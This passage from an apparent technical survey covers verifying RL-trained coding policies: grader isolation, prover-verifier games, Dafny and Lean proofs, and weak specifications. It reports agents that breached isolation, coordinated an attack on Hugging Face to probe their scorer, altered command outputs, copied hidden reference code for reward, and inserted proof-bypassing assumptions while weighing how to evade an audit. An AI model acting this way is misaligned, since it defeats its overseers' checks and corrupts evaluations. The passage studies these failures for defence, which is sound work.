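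The gain may also overstate how much the policy's ability improved. A flagged pass counts as a failure even if the agent could have fixed the bug unaided, so some of the gain may come from the agent no longer looking up fixes it didn't need. An independent test could settle both questions by giving the two policies new bugs with no published fix, in an environment where they can't reach the tests.

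### Agents that investigate their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating, not training, tried to find out how a benchmark scored them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

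Many of these agents faced tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 (of 898) that none of its models had ever solved. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that policies turn to tampering when honest work rarely earns reward, although this evaluation gave no training reward.

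Earlier training may have contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common during a training run used to develop the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them. In one training example from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent had to recreate a software library. It was allowed to send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs, much as a prover and verifier exchange messages. The agent instead got access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

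### What isolation restores and what it leaves

A trainer can restore the boundary of the proof model by treating everything from the agent as a message:

1. Take only the finished program from the agent's workspace.
2. Load the task and the tests from storage that the agent could never write to.
3. Run the program in a separate sandbox that contains the test inputs but not the expected outputs.
4. Compare the outputs somewhere the program can't reach.

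The program can then affect the verdict only through its outputs. Such measures can help a great deal in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which hardening the graders for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

Isolation doesn't correct errors inside the check. A fixed test suite still accepts stored answers, and each verdict still reveals something about the tests. If agents working on the same task can communicate, they can pool what they learn from their verdicts, so a bound that depends on the number of verdicts has to count those given to all the agents.

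The boundary is also software, and it may fail. Let β be the probability that the prover breaches it during a check. A false claim can pass either after a breach or without one, so

Pr(accept a false claim) ≤ β + ε_s.

With forty rounds of the graph protocol, ε_s is 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. If β is 1%, the bound on the total is still about 1%, and more rounds won't lower it. Training can also raise β if breaches earn rewards.

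A monitor can judge only the record it receives, so that record needs its own protection from the policy. METR found altered command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident, and the alterations all appear to be small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see.

Coding agents often can't work in complete isolation because many tasks require them to download software packages. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access during the July evaluation, but they could use an internal service that supplied packages. They turned this service into a message board and used it to reach the internet.

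## Can soundness be learned by training prover and verifier against each other?

Isolation protects a verifier from tampering but does not correct its errors. A developer could try to remove those errors by training the verifier against a prover rewarded for fooling it. In experiments, this makes verifiers harder to fool. In theory, it can produce a sound verifier, but only at an equilibrium that nobody knows how to reach reliably with large neural networks.

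### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned the interactive proof into a game between two neural networks. The prover sees a claim and sends one message. The verifier, which is too weak to judge the claim alone, reads both and outputs a probability v that the claim is true. Each network has its own loss to minimise:

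- The verifier's loss is −log v for a true claim and −log(1 − v) for a false one, so it gains by being right.
- The prover's loss is −log v for every claim, so it gains by being believed.

Raising v lowers both losses when the claim is true, which favours completeness, but when the claim is false it lowers the prover's loss and raises the verifier's, which gives the verifier an incentive to lower v and so favours soundness.

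The result depends on whether the prover or the verifier is first to fix its strategy for all claims. If the prover goes first, the verifier can learn what the prover's messages reveal about the truth. The prover then does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, so no useful protocol develops.

If the verifier moves first, the prover replies with the strategy most likely to make it accept, so the verifier must choose a strategy that withstands the best reply. Game theorists call the resulting pair of strategies a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. If even that reply can't get a false claim accepted, no other prover's reply can, so an equilibrium could provide soundness against every prover. The claim must also arrive after the verifier has moved. Otherwise the verifier could hard-code the right answer to that one claim without learning to check anything.

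If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Every complete and sound pair is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a pair in which the verifier ignores the prover's messages and the prover sends useless ones.

Anil and colleagues tried the game on 10 × 10 images containing a coloured plus sign. The verifier had to name the colour but could process only part of the image, and the prover learned to send it coordinates. They then froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier scored 1.0 against the first attack and 0.99 against the second, where 1 means rejecting every false claim. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim. Anil and colleagues note that convincing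 false proofs may still exist but be hard to find.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, brought the game to large language models, using school mathematics problems with known answers. Prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier had only a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round went as follows:

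1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. The prover, a single model, receives a prompt that makes it either "helpful" or "sneaky". Reinforcement learning rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.
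3. The new solutions join the verifier's examples, and both models restart from their original weights.

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to keep solutions easy to check. When they rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged these solutions less accurately than the starting model's. After the helpful prover was trained against the small verifier, the contractors judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems than that model.

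It still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

To measure robustness, they trained separate provers to fool each round's verifier, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded. Attacks generally took more steps in later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round.

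A verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they may also have chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

The choice of reward also mattered. Under one alternative reward, the helpful and sneaky provers wrote so differently that a very small model could tell them apart. A verifier can then do well by recognising which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the reasoning. That skill would be useless for checking solutions from an ordinary policy, which has no assigned role.

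Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers of the same model family, meaning a certain size, architecture and training method, so the definition doesn't cover a larger prover. Even within the family, they know of no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee remove the legibility tax by splitting the prover into two models. A solver learns only to get correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. The verifier plays the game with the translator, which again has two roles. The faithful translator argues for the solver's answer, and the sneaky one argues for a wrong answer.

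They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, again on school mathematics:

| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The preserved accuracy is unsurprising because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The evidence is weak for the more important claim, that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. They also suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof.

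It is easy to check that two solutions to a mathematics problem give the same number. A translator that rewrote a program to make it clearer would have to preserve the program's behaviour on every input, and checking that is the circuit equivalence problem again. The translator could avoid this problem by leaving the program unchanged and only adding an explanation.

### When an equilibrium guarantees soundness

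Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-leading equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness. Anil and colleagues had proved the same for their own game. Yet Hammond and Adam-Day state that in Anil's game such an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the best verifier available.

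The theorem by Kirchner and colleagues lets the prover use any deterministic rule for turning problems into solutions. Every problem must have at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prover must always earn more for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't. The proof also assumes that the verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero, which is possible only if a perfect verifier is among the available strategies. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would gain by submitting it, and the verifier's loss would be above zero, contradicting that assumption.

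Anil and colleagues likewise assume that a deterministic, error-free verifier exists. Minimising the average loss is then enough, because an average of non-negative losses is zero only if every loss is zero.

Hammond and Adam-Day require only that the completeness and soundness errors sum to less than 1, as in the standard definition of an interactive proof. If no perfect verifier is available, reducing some errors means accepting others, and an average loss gives little weight to errors on rare claims.

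The probabilities in their own example of an equilibrium that isn't sufficient don't match the strategies they define, but a simpler case leads to the same conclusion. Take 1,000 equally likely claims, half of them false, and two verifiers whose verdicts don't depend on the prover's messages:

- Verifier A accepts every true claim, and each false claim with probability 1/2. Its errors are 0 and 1/2, so it gives a valid proof system.
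- Verifier B is right about 998 claims but always rejects one true claim and always accepts one false claim. Both of its errors are 1.

Strategy A gives the wrong verdict 25% of the time and strategy B 0.2%. If the verifier may mix the two at random, Anil's loss is lowest when the verifier uses B about 99% of the time. This mix is the equilibrium, but it is far from valid because its completeness and soundness errors are both about 0.99.

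A valid pair need not be an equilibrium either. In an example by Hammond and Adam-Day, the verifier accepts every true claim that the prover argues well and accepts no false claim with probability above 5/8, so the pair is valid. But it is not an equilibrium, because the prover gets one false claim accepted with probability 3/8 and could raise this to 5/8 by sending a different message.

Hammond and Adam-Day restore the equivalence with a different game, in which the verifier may question the prover over several rounds. The verifier's loss is the sum of its worst-case completeness and soundness errors, and the prover's loss is the completeness error minus the soundness error. In this game, a prover-verifier pair is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium.

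| Result | Verifier's loss | Best available verifier | Is equilibrium equivalent to a proof system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Average | Perfect | Yes |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Average | Perfect | Yes |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, on Anil's game | Average | Valid but imperfect | No |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, on their own game | Worst case | Valid but imperfect | Yes, approximately |

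The last result depends heavily on how "approximate" is defined. Hammond and Adam-Day set the verifier's tolerance so that its strategy qualifies whenever its two errors sum to less than 1. The theorem therefore restates the definition of a proof system in game-theoretic terms. The remaining difficulty is finding the equilibrium, which they call far from straightforward.

### Minimising the worst case

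The worst-case loss is hard to minimise because the claim the verifier handles worst may not be in the trainer's sample. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which minimising the average loss also brings the worst-case loss close to its minimum. Roughly, the worst loss in the sample must be close to the worst loss anywhere, and the verifier with the lowest average loss must also have a worst loss in the sample that is close to the lowest achievable.

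They show that the first condition holds if, among other things, the loss changes only gradually between similar inputs. This is a poor assumption for code, because changing one character can make a correct program wrong. A verifier that gives the two programs almost the same verdict must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

Alternatively, the trainer can add an adversary that looks for the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. With an ideal adversary, the equilibria are the same as in the worst-case game. A sneaky prover that writes its own incorrect programs partly fills this role, but it finds only the weaknesses that its training leads it to.

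### An experiment on code

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on programs from APPS, a collection of Python problems described in plain English. For each of 4,877 problems, they took one correct human-written solution and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into another. They kept the altered program only if it was valid Python and failed at least one test. The median change was seven characters. They set aside a tenth of the data for testing.

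GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Messages had a limit of 150 words, and the verifier couldn't run the program. Training took eight rounds of *expert iteration*, in which the trainer keeps the conversations that earned a model a reward and fine-tunes the original model on all those collected so far. The protocols differ in what the verifier hears before its verdict:

| Protocol | What the verifier hears |
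|---|---|
| Solo verifier | Nothing |
| Anil's game | One message from a prover |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | One message from either a helpful or an unhelpful prover, without knowing which |
| Debate | Answers from two provers who argue for opposite verdicts |
| Neural interactive proof | Answers from one prover to a series of questions |
| The same with two provers | Answers from two provers who can't talk to each other |

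They also tested versions of the last two protocols that discourage the prover from revealing anything beyond the verdict.

Every protocol modestly outperformed the solo verifier on the test programs. The neural interactive proofs with one and two provers gained the most, about 11%. They also rejected fewer correct programs than the other protocols did.

To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran ten conversations about each test program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged all ten times. Repeating the check and taking a majority vote can't correct such errors. Most protocols misjudged far fewer programs in this way than the solo verifier did, and the version with two provers misjudged the fewest.

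Part of the advantage may come from a badly trained baseline. The solo verifier and the verifier in debates started out reluctant to accept programs. Expert iteration made this worse because it keeps only conversations that end in a correct verdict, and when the verifier rejects nearly everything, those are mostly conversations about buggy programs. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replaced the verifier's verdict with the true answer in some of the training conversations, starting at 80% and falling to zero. The solo verifier became much more accurate. The other protocols changed little on average, though some improved and others got worse. In all of the protocols, there were fewer programs that the verifier always misjudged, and the improvement was especially strong in debate.

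They suspect debate also suffered from an asymmetry, in that a prover arguing against a program has to point to only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line.

The count of programs misjudged ten times is closer to soundness error than average accuracy is, but it covers only a fixed set of bugs that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The prover could choose only its arguments, whereas a policy in training also writes the program and could learn to write the bugs that its arguments defend best. Hammond and Adam-Day say that their work, in its current form, should not be taken as a guarantee of safety.

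The labels also depended on tests. Every buggy program had to fail at least one, so the verifier was never shown a wrong program that passed them all. A learned verifier would need to catch such programs to improve on a test suite.

### From equilibrium to a trained verifier

The theorems concern a prover that has found the best possible reply to the verifier. Gradient training usually finds a *local* equilibrium at best, where no small change to the prover's parameters would improve its reply, but a completely different trick might still fool the verifier.

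Even local equilibria are hard to compute. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method that converges to one with high probability if the prover learns much faster than the verifier, but its exact updates are intractable for large provers, and they didn't use it in their code experiment. Anil and colleagues aimed for Nash equilibria because Stackelberg equilibria often took too much computation to find. They warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. Kirchner and colleagues have no guarantee that their training rounds end at an equilibrium.

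Suppose that the best attack found so far gets false claims past the current verifier at a rate a. Then

a ≤ ε_s ≤ 1.

Training the verifier on examples of this attack can lower *a*, but it may not lower the soundness error ε_s, because an untried attack could still succeed every time. The only proven upper bound on ε_s is 1, however many rounds the game lasts.

The experiments give some reason to worry about untried attacks. In another version of their game, Kirchner and colleagues gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for convincing the verifier. This prover generally took longer to fool the verifier as the rounds progressed. But the verifier's robustness to provers trained on the other two rewards improved only sometimes.

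Old attacks can also return. Each new verifier trains on examples from earlier provers, and what it learns depends on how much the trainer keeps from each. Kim and Lee give each round's examples twice the weight of the previous round's. They ran only two rounds of translator training, but after ten, the starting model's examples would carry 1/2,047 of the total weight. A verifier might then no longer detect the earliest attacks.

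### Verifiers that evolve with the policy

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, argues that every verifier for a coding agent only approximates what the user wants, and that users often can't say what they want until they see a result that lacks it. Training then teaches the policy to exploit the difference between what the verifier rewards and what the user wants. The paper concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as the policy improves, so the verifier has to keep evolving along with it.

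They judge a verifier by whether it is cheap enough to use in training, reflects what the user wants and stays reliable when a model is optimised against it. They argue that most methods meet only two of these criteria. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but capture little of the user's intent. Language models used as judges capture more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too slow and expensive.

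In their work on websites, the team changed the verifier in response to the policy. A judge that scored source code and screenshots led the policy to write ever longer code, which raised its scores. The team replaced it with a judge that clicks through the finished site in a browser and scores what happens. With the new judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team also updated its behaviour monitor in response to the policy during training. Both cases show that a better verifier can stop a known exploit, but not that the next exploit will be found before training has rewarded it many times.

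The claim that no fixed verifier can last is also too broad. The verifier for greatest common divisors in Amit and colleagues' experiment has zero soundness error and will never need an update, however capable the prover becomes. Rice's theorem, which the Qwen Team cites in support of the claim, only rules out a verifier that is right about every program. A fixed verifier can reject every wrong program if it also rejects some correct ones. The argument against fixed verifiers is much stronger for tasks whose requirements nobody has written down precisely.

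An evolving verifier can provide a weaker guarantee than a soundness bound, but still a useful one. It can make known attacks require more training, which Kirchner and colleagues measured in steps. Balcan and colleagues' limit on the total number of mistakes a learning verifier makes would also apply if the verifier received the correct label after every verdict, but few training runs could supply those labels.

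A trainer can also freeze the policy and the verifier and measure the error by having experts examine accepted programs picked at random. If they find none wrong among 300, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% of all accepted programs are wrong, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. The next training update makes this estimate out of date. It lasts longer for a model whose weights no longer change, if users give it tasks like those in the audit and don't let it retry until the verifier accepts.

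## Do machine-checked proofs restore the guarantee?

If a proof checker's logic is sound and its software works correctly, it never accepts a proof of a false claim, so its soundness error stays at zero however much a code generator is trained against it. But the checker only verifies that a program meets a formal specification, and a program can do that without doing what people wanted.

### Proof-carrying code

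Untrusted code was a problem long before language models wrote it. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), asked how an operating system can safely run a stranger's program inside its kernel, where a faulty memory access can crash the whole machine. Their answer was proof-carrying code, which Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), worked out in more detail:

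1. The consumer, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy, for example a rule about which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The producer derives a logical formula from its code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
4. The consumer derives the formula again from the code it received, checks the proof against it, and then runs the code without further checks.

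The consumer repeats the derivation because a dishonest producer could otherwise prove an easier formula. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered code still satisfies the policy. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, while the core of Necula's proof checker is only a couple of pages of code. Skipping run-time checks also makes the code faster. Necula's network packet filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in a language that checks every memory access.

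In code training, the policy is the producer and the trainer is the consumer. The checker is deterministic and has no secret state, so the policy can read its source code and see a million verdicts without making any false claim easier to prove. Completeness suffers, because the policy gets no reward for a correct program if it can't find a proof.

Necula's policies mainly covered safety. A packet filter that reads only permitted memory can still select the wrong packets, and ruling that out requires a specification of the program's results.

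### From a program to proof obligations

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification consists mainly of preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which the results must satisfy. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* gives the example of a program that looks for a value x in an array a of length n and returns an index i. There are three postconditions:

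1. i is between 0 and n.
2. If i is less than n, then a[i] = x.
3. No entry before position i equals x.

The only correct result is the position of the first x, or n if the array doesn't contain x. The obvious program starts at i = 0, returns i if a[i] = x, and otherwise adds 1 to i until it reaches n.

Dafny can't try every array. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds each time the loop starts another pass. Here the invariant is that i is between 0 and n and that no entry before position i equals x. The programmer, or the model, has to supply it. Dafny then generates these proof obligations:

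- The invariant holds at the start, because position 0 has no earlier entries.
- Each pass preserves it. If a[i] is not x, then no entry before position i + 1 equals x.
- Every array access is valid, because the loop reads a[i] only while i is less than n.
- The loop ends, because n − i falls by one in each pass and never drops below zero.
- The postconditions hold at both exits. If the program stops at a match, the invariant rules out an earlier one. If it reaches the end, i = n and the invariant covers the whole array.

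Dafny passes the obligations to an SMT solver, which looks for values that would make one of them false. If the solver proves that none exist, the program is correct for arrays of every length. If the solver reaches no answer, Dafny rejects the program, even though it may be correct.

Without the third postcondition, a program that always returns n, without looking at the array, meets the other two, because n is in range and the second postcondition applies only if i is less than n. If the second is missing instead, a program can always return 0, since nothing comes before position 0. Dafny correctly verifies both programs, because each meets the specification it received.

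Even the full specification relies on Dafny's rule that a program may change an existing array only if its specification permits the change. Without this rule, a program could satisfy all three postconditions by writing x into the first entry of the array and returning 0.

### What the guarantee rests on

A verified program is only as trustworthy as the proof checker, any solver the checker relies on, the mathematical description of how programs run, and the specification.

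Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, but the software around it is large. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a proof-search command report success even though the kernel had never checked the finished theorem. The bug affected at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Another command, `native_decide`, proves statements by compiling and running code. Anyone who allows it has to trust the whole compiler, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. The Lean community has since released a stricter evaluator called comparator, which blocks this command and limits the axioms a proof may use.

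Dafny requires users to trust more software than Lean's kernel does. It translates the program into formulas for a solver and accepts the solver's result without a proof that a small checker could verify. A bug in the translation or the solver could let a wrong program pass.

The description of how programs run can also be wrong. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. According to *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), CompCert's description of PowerPC processors set no limit on the size of certain numbers inside an instruction, although a real instruction has a limited number of bits for them.

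Silva and colleagues also recall a gap in the specification of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The system carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. When other researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, the system still passed verification. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect implementation to pass.

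### Training on proof obligations

A verifier's verdict alone makes a poor training reward, because a model that has to write a program and its proof rarely succeeds at first. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* therefore gives partial credit for the obligations that an attempt does prove. The grade is

Ω = (sum of w_c × r_c) / (sum of w_c),

where r_c is the share of obligations of kind c that the verifier could prove and w_c is a weight. When the model writes both program and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety conditions 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has three postconditions and two safety conditions, and an attempt leaves one postcondition unproved. Its grade is (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.78. The number of obligations comes from the task and stays fixed, so a model can't raise its grade by adding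 easy ones.

A policy could still cheat by weakening the specification, or by using a command that tells the verifier to assume what the program should prove. An audit of every submission looks for both. It compares the submitted specification with the original clause by clause, and searches the program for commands that bypass proof. The scores make either kind of cheating worse than an honest failure:

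| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes something instead of proving it | −2 or less |

The comparison of specifications has a known right answer, but the search relies on a list of forbidden commands, so it would miss any that the list omits. In one episode, the model inferred that no program could meet the specification, so it inserted an assumption. The verifier reported that every obligation held, but the audit penalised the submission. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

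Early in training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, failed the audit, depending on the model. For the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the rate fell to near zero. The share of held-out DafnyBench tasks for which this model wrote a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, but reached only 71.0% with a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings. On SWE-Proof, whose specifications describe bug fixes in Python projects, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%.

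For each run, the experimenters tested the model on the held-out tasks every five steps and reported the best score, which favours checkpoints that did well by chance. On DafnyBench's 124 held-out tasks, a score near 93.5% has a standard error of about two points, so choosing the best checkpoint can explain only a small part of the 27-point gain. The model also improved from 67.9% to 92.4% on HumanEval-Dafny, which was not used in its training.

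The SWE-Proof scores are harder to interpret. The held-out set has 109 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 109 gives the reported 56.3%. That figure matches 18 out of 32, so these scores may come from a smaller sample.

### A proof about a model of the fix

In SWE-Proof, the proof is about a separate program that models the behaviour the bug fix should produce. Nagini, a verifier for Python, checks this program but not the repository. In a further experiment, the agent also had to write a patch for the repository, and the project's withheld tests were used to grade it. The share of episodes with a fully verified model program reached 88.1%, while the share of patches that passed the tests reached 72.5%.

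Each figure is the highest of eight evaluations, and the two come from different points in the run. In the last evaluation, the agent verified its model program in 95 of 109 tasks and passed the tests in 79. In at least 16 tasks, it proved its model correct but submitted a patch that failed the tests. Some of those patches may have been correct, since these test suites reject some valid fixes. But nothing in the proof connects the model program to the patch, so the proof is still valid if the patch fixes a bug in one function and misses the same bug in another.

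Training rewarded the proof and the patch together, so it is unclear whether learning to prove the model program helped the agent fix bugs. The share of successful patches rose steadily from 59.6% when a second model helped complete the proofs, but showed no clear trend without that help.

Developers can connect a formal model to real code by testing one against the other. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes how Amazon does this for Cedar, a language for access rules, by comparing a Lean specification with the production Rust code. The proof covers every input, but only for the model. If the test inputs are random, the (1 − δ)^m bound applies to the claim that the model and the code agree.

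### How often are specifications weak?

An audit that keeps the specification intact doesn't help if the specification was weak from the start. Tan trained open models on Dafny verdicts, using tasks derived from the APPS programming problems. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan then removed vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its programs after seeing the verifier's errors, and the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs aren't directly comparable because both the tasks and the training method changed, but the second result is better evidence of programming ability.

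If the checker is sound, the average reward R is a lower bound on the share of programs that meet their specifications. Let w be the share of tasks whose specification allows a wrong program. At most a share w of the outputs can be verified and still be wrong, so at least a share R − w does what people meant. If R is 0.9 and w is 0.3, this lower bound is only 0.6.

If language models write the specifications, w could be large. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five models write specifications and proofs for Rust programs, and examined 7,081 results that the verifier Verus had accepted. They checked whether each specification was vacuous, whether it handled example inputs and outputs correctly, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

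The other 57.7% weren't all defective. About a quarter of the accepted specifications had a concrete counterexample or a proof of vacuity against them. For another 29%, the only evidence of a defect was a failed attempt to prove part of the equivalence, which can happen even if the specifications agree on every permitted input. Only about 1.5% were vacuous, meaning they excluded every input or allowed every output.

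Missing requirements were a more common problem than vacuity. One function was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection, but its specification required only the right length, not that the list come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification. The models in this study weren't being trained on the verifier's verdicts, and such training could make weak specifications more common because they are easier to satisfy.

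Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows two different results for the same input. By this definition, 3,323 of 3,910 verified Dafny methods had weak specifications. Most of the methods came from VeriEquivBench, whose makers asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification per problem, so the overall share is poor evidence about ordinary practice. But in files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were still weak by Silva's definition. In the other source, Dafny-Synthesis, 51 of 218 specifications (23%) were weak.

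A weak specification is sometimes appropriate, because some tasks have several right answers. If a collection contains two shortest lists, either may be acceptable. But one specification labelled strong, for a function that counts the rungs to add to a ladder, required only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes verification, even though the right answer for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462.

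### Errors in formal benchmarks

Specification errors also affect mathematics, where models train and compete on theorems in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks in 13 versions, with about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, but this count includes repeats, because several versions contain the same problems, and not every finding is an error. Many are warnings about Lean's conventions. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which can silently change what a theorem means.

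For 398 findings, the checks produced a mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the theorem's assumptions. Half came from one benchmark, ProverBench, and concerned axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If a problem file declares its own theorem as an axiom, a model can "prove" the theorem by citing that axiom.

One combinatorics problem had contradictory assumptions. It described N as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But 0 counted as a period under the formal definition, so no positive N could meet the requirement, and any conclusion could be proved.

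Defects in benchmark problems can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove. Two models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing weakened statements in another benchmark, ProofNet, lowered the models' scores.

A capable prover can exploit a weak statement even if nobody intends it to. Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than the question Erdős meant to ask. Nobody noticed the error until the system found a trivial proof.

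### Checking the specification

Some defects in specifications can be proved. Silva and colleagues show that a specification is weak by making small changes to a verified program until they find a version that still verifies but gives a different result on some input. They use Dafny to show that a specification is strong, by proving that any two permitted results for the same input are equal.

The array search passes this second test. Suppose the specification allowed two results, i and j, with i smaller than j. Then i is less than n, so the second postcondition requires a[i] = x. But the third postcondition, applied to j, requires that a[i] not equal x. Without the third postcondition, the specification would allow both the first position of x and n for any array that contains x.

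A strong specification can still be wrong. One that required the last x instead of the first would also allow only one result, and nothing in the formal text would reveal the mistake. Wang and colleagues compare specifications with references for this reason, but references contain errors too. They selected 61 suspicious references out of 762 and judged 36 to be probably defective. After they restored a missing requirement in one of these, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed the comparison proved equivalent to the corrected reference.

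Another approach tests the specification on examples. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) has agents turn competitive programming problems into specifications, which it runs on test cases. *SpecRL* (2026) rewards a model for writing specifications that reject wrong outputs. When Wang and colleagues deliberately loosened the postconditions of 415 specifications, their example cases exposed 334 of the changes (80%). A fixed set of examples can miss errors in a specification, just as it can in a program.

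Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *ProofPulse*, look instead at which parts of a program and its specification the proof depends on. A precondition that no proof uses may be unnecessary, and a proof that barely depends on the program may be vacuous. Their tool gives useful warnings but can't determine what the programmer intended.

### Is there anything left to exploit?

Gupta and Joshi report that Srivastava and Aggarwal, in an earlier survey, argued that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. That is nearly right about the formal claim, since a policy can get a false theorem past the checker only if the trusted software has a bug. For the array search, where three short postconditions determine the result, a policy has almost nothing to exploit. It could still write a very slow program, since the specification doesn't limit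 running time.

Gupta and Joshi reply that the Lean kernel certifies only the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. On this view, a policy can exploit the specification instead of the checker. Tan's experiment supports this, because the models earned rewards for programs that met their specifications but did not solve the intended problem.

Moving the weakness to the specification is still an improvement if someone other than the policy writes the specification and finalizes it before training. Unlike a fixed test suite, a good specification rejects every wrong program. Reviewers can also look for mistakes in advance, for example by having a strong model attack each specification and examining suspiciously short solutions. Programs that ignore their input and return a default value deserve particular attention because they can satisfy weak specifications on many tasks,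 and training tends to amplify errors that many tasks share.

This advantage shrinks as specifications get longer. The median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, whose tasks are closer to real software. At 117 lines, a reviewer may overlook a missing requirement as easily as a bug in the code.
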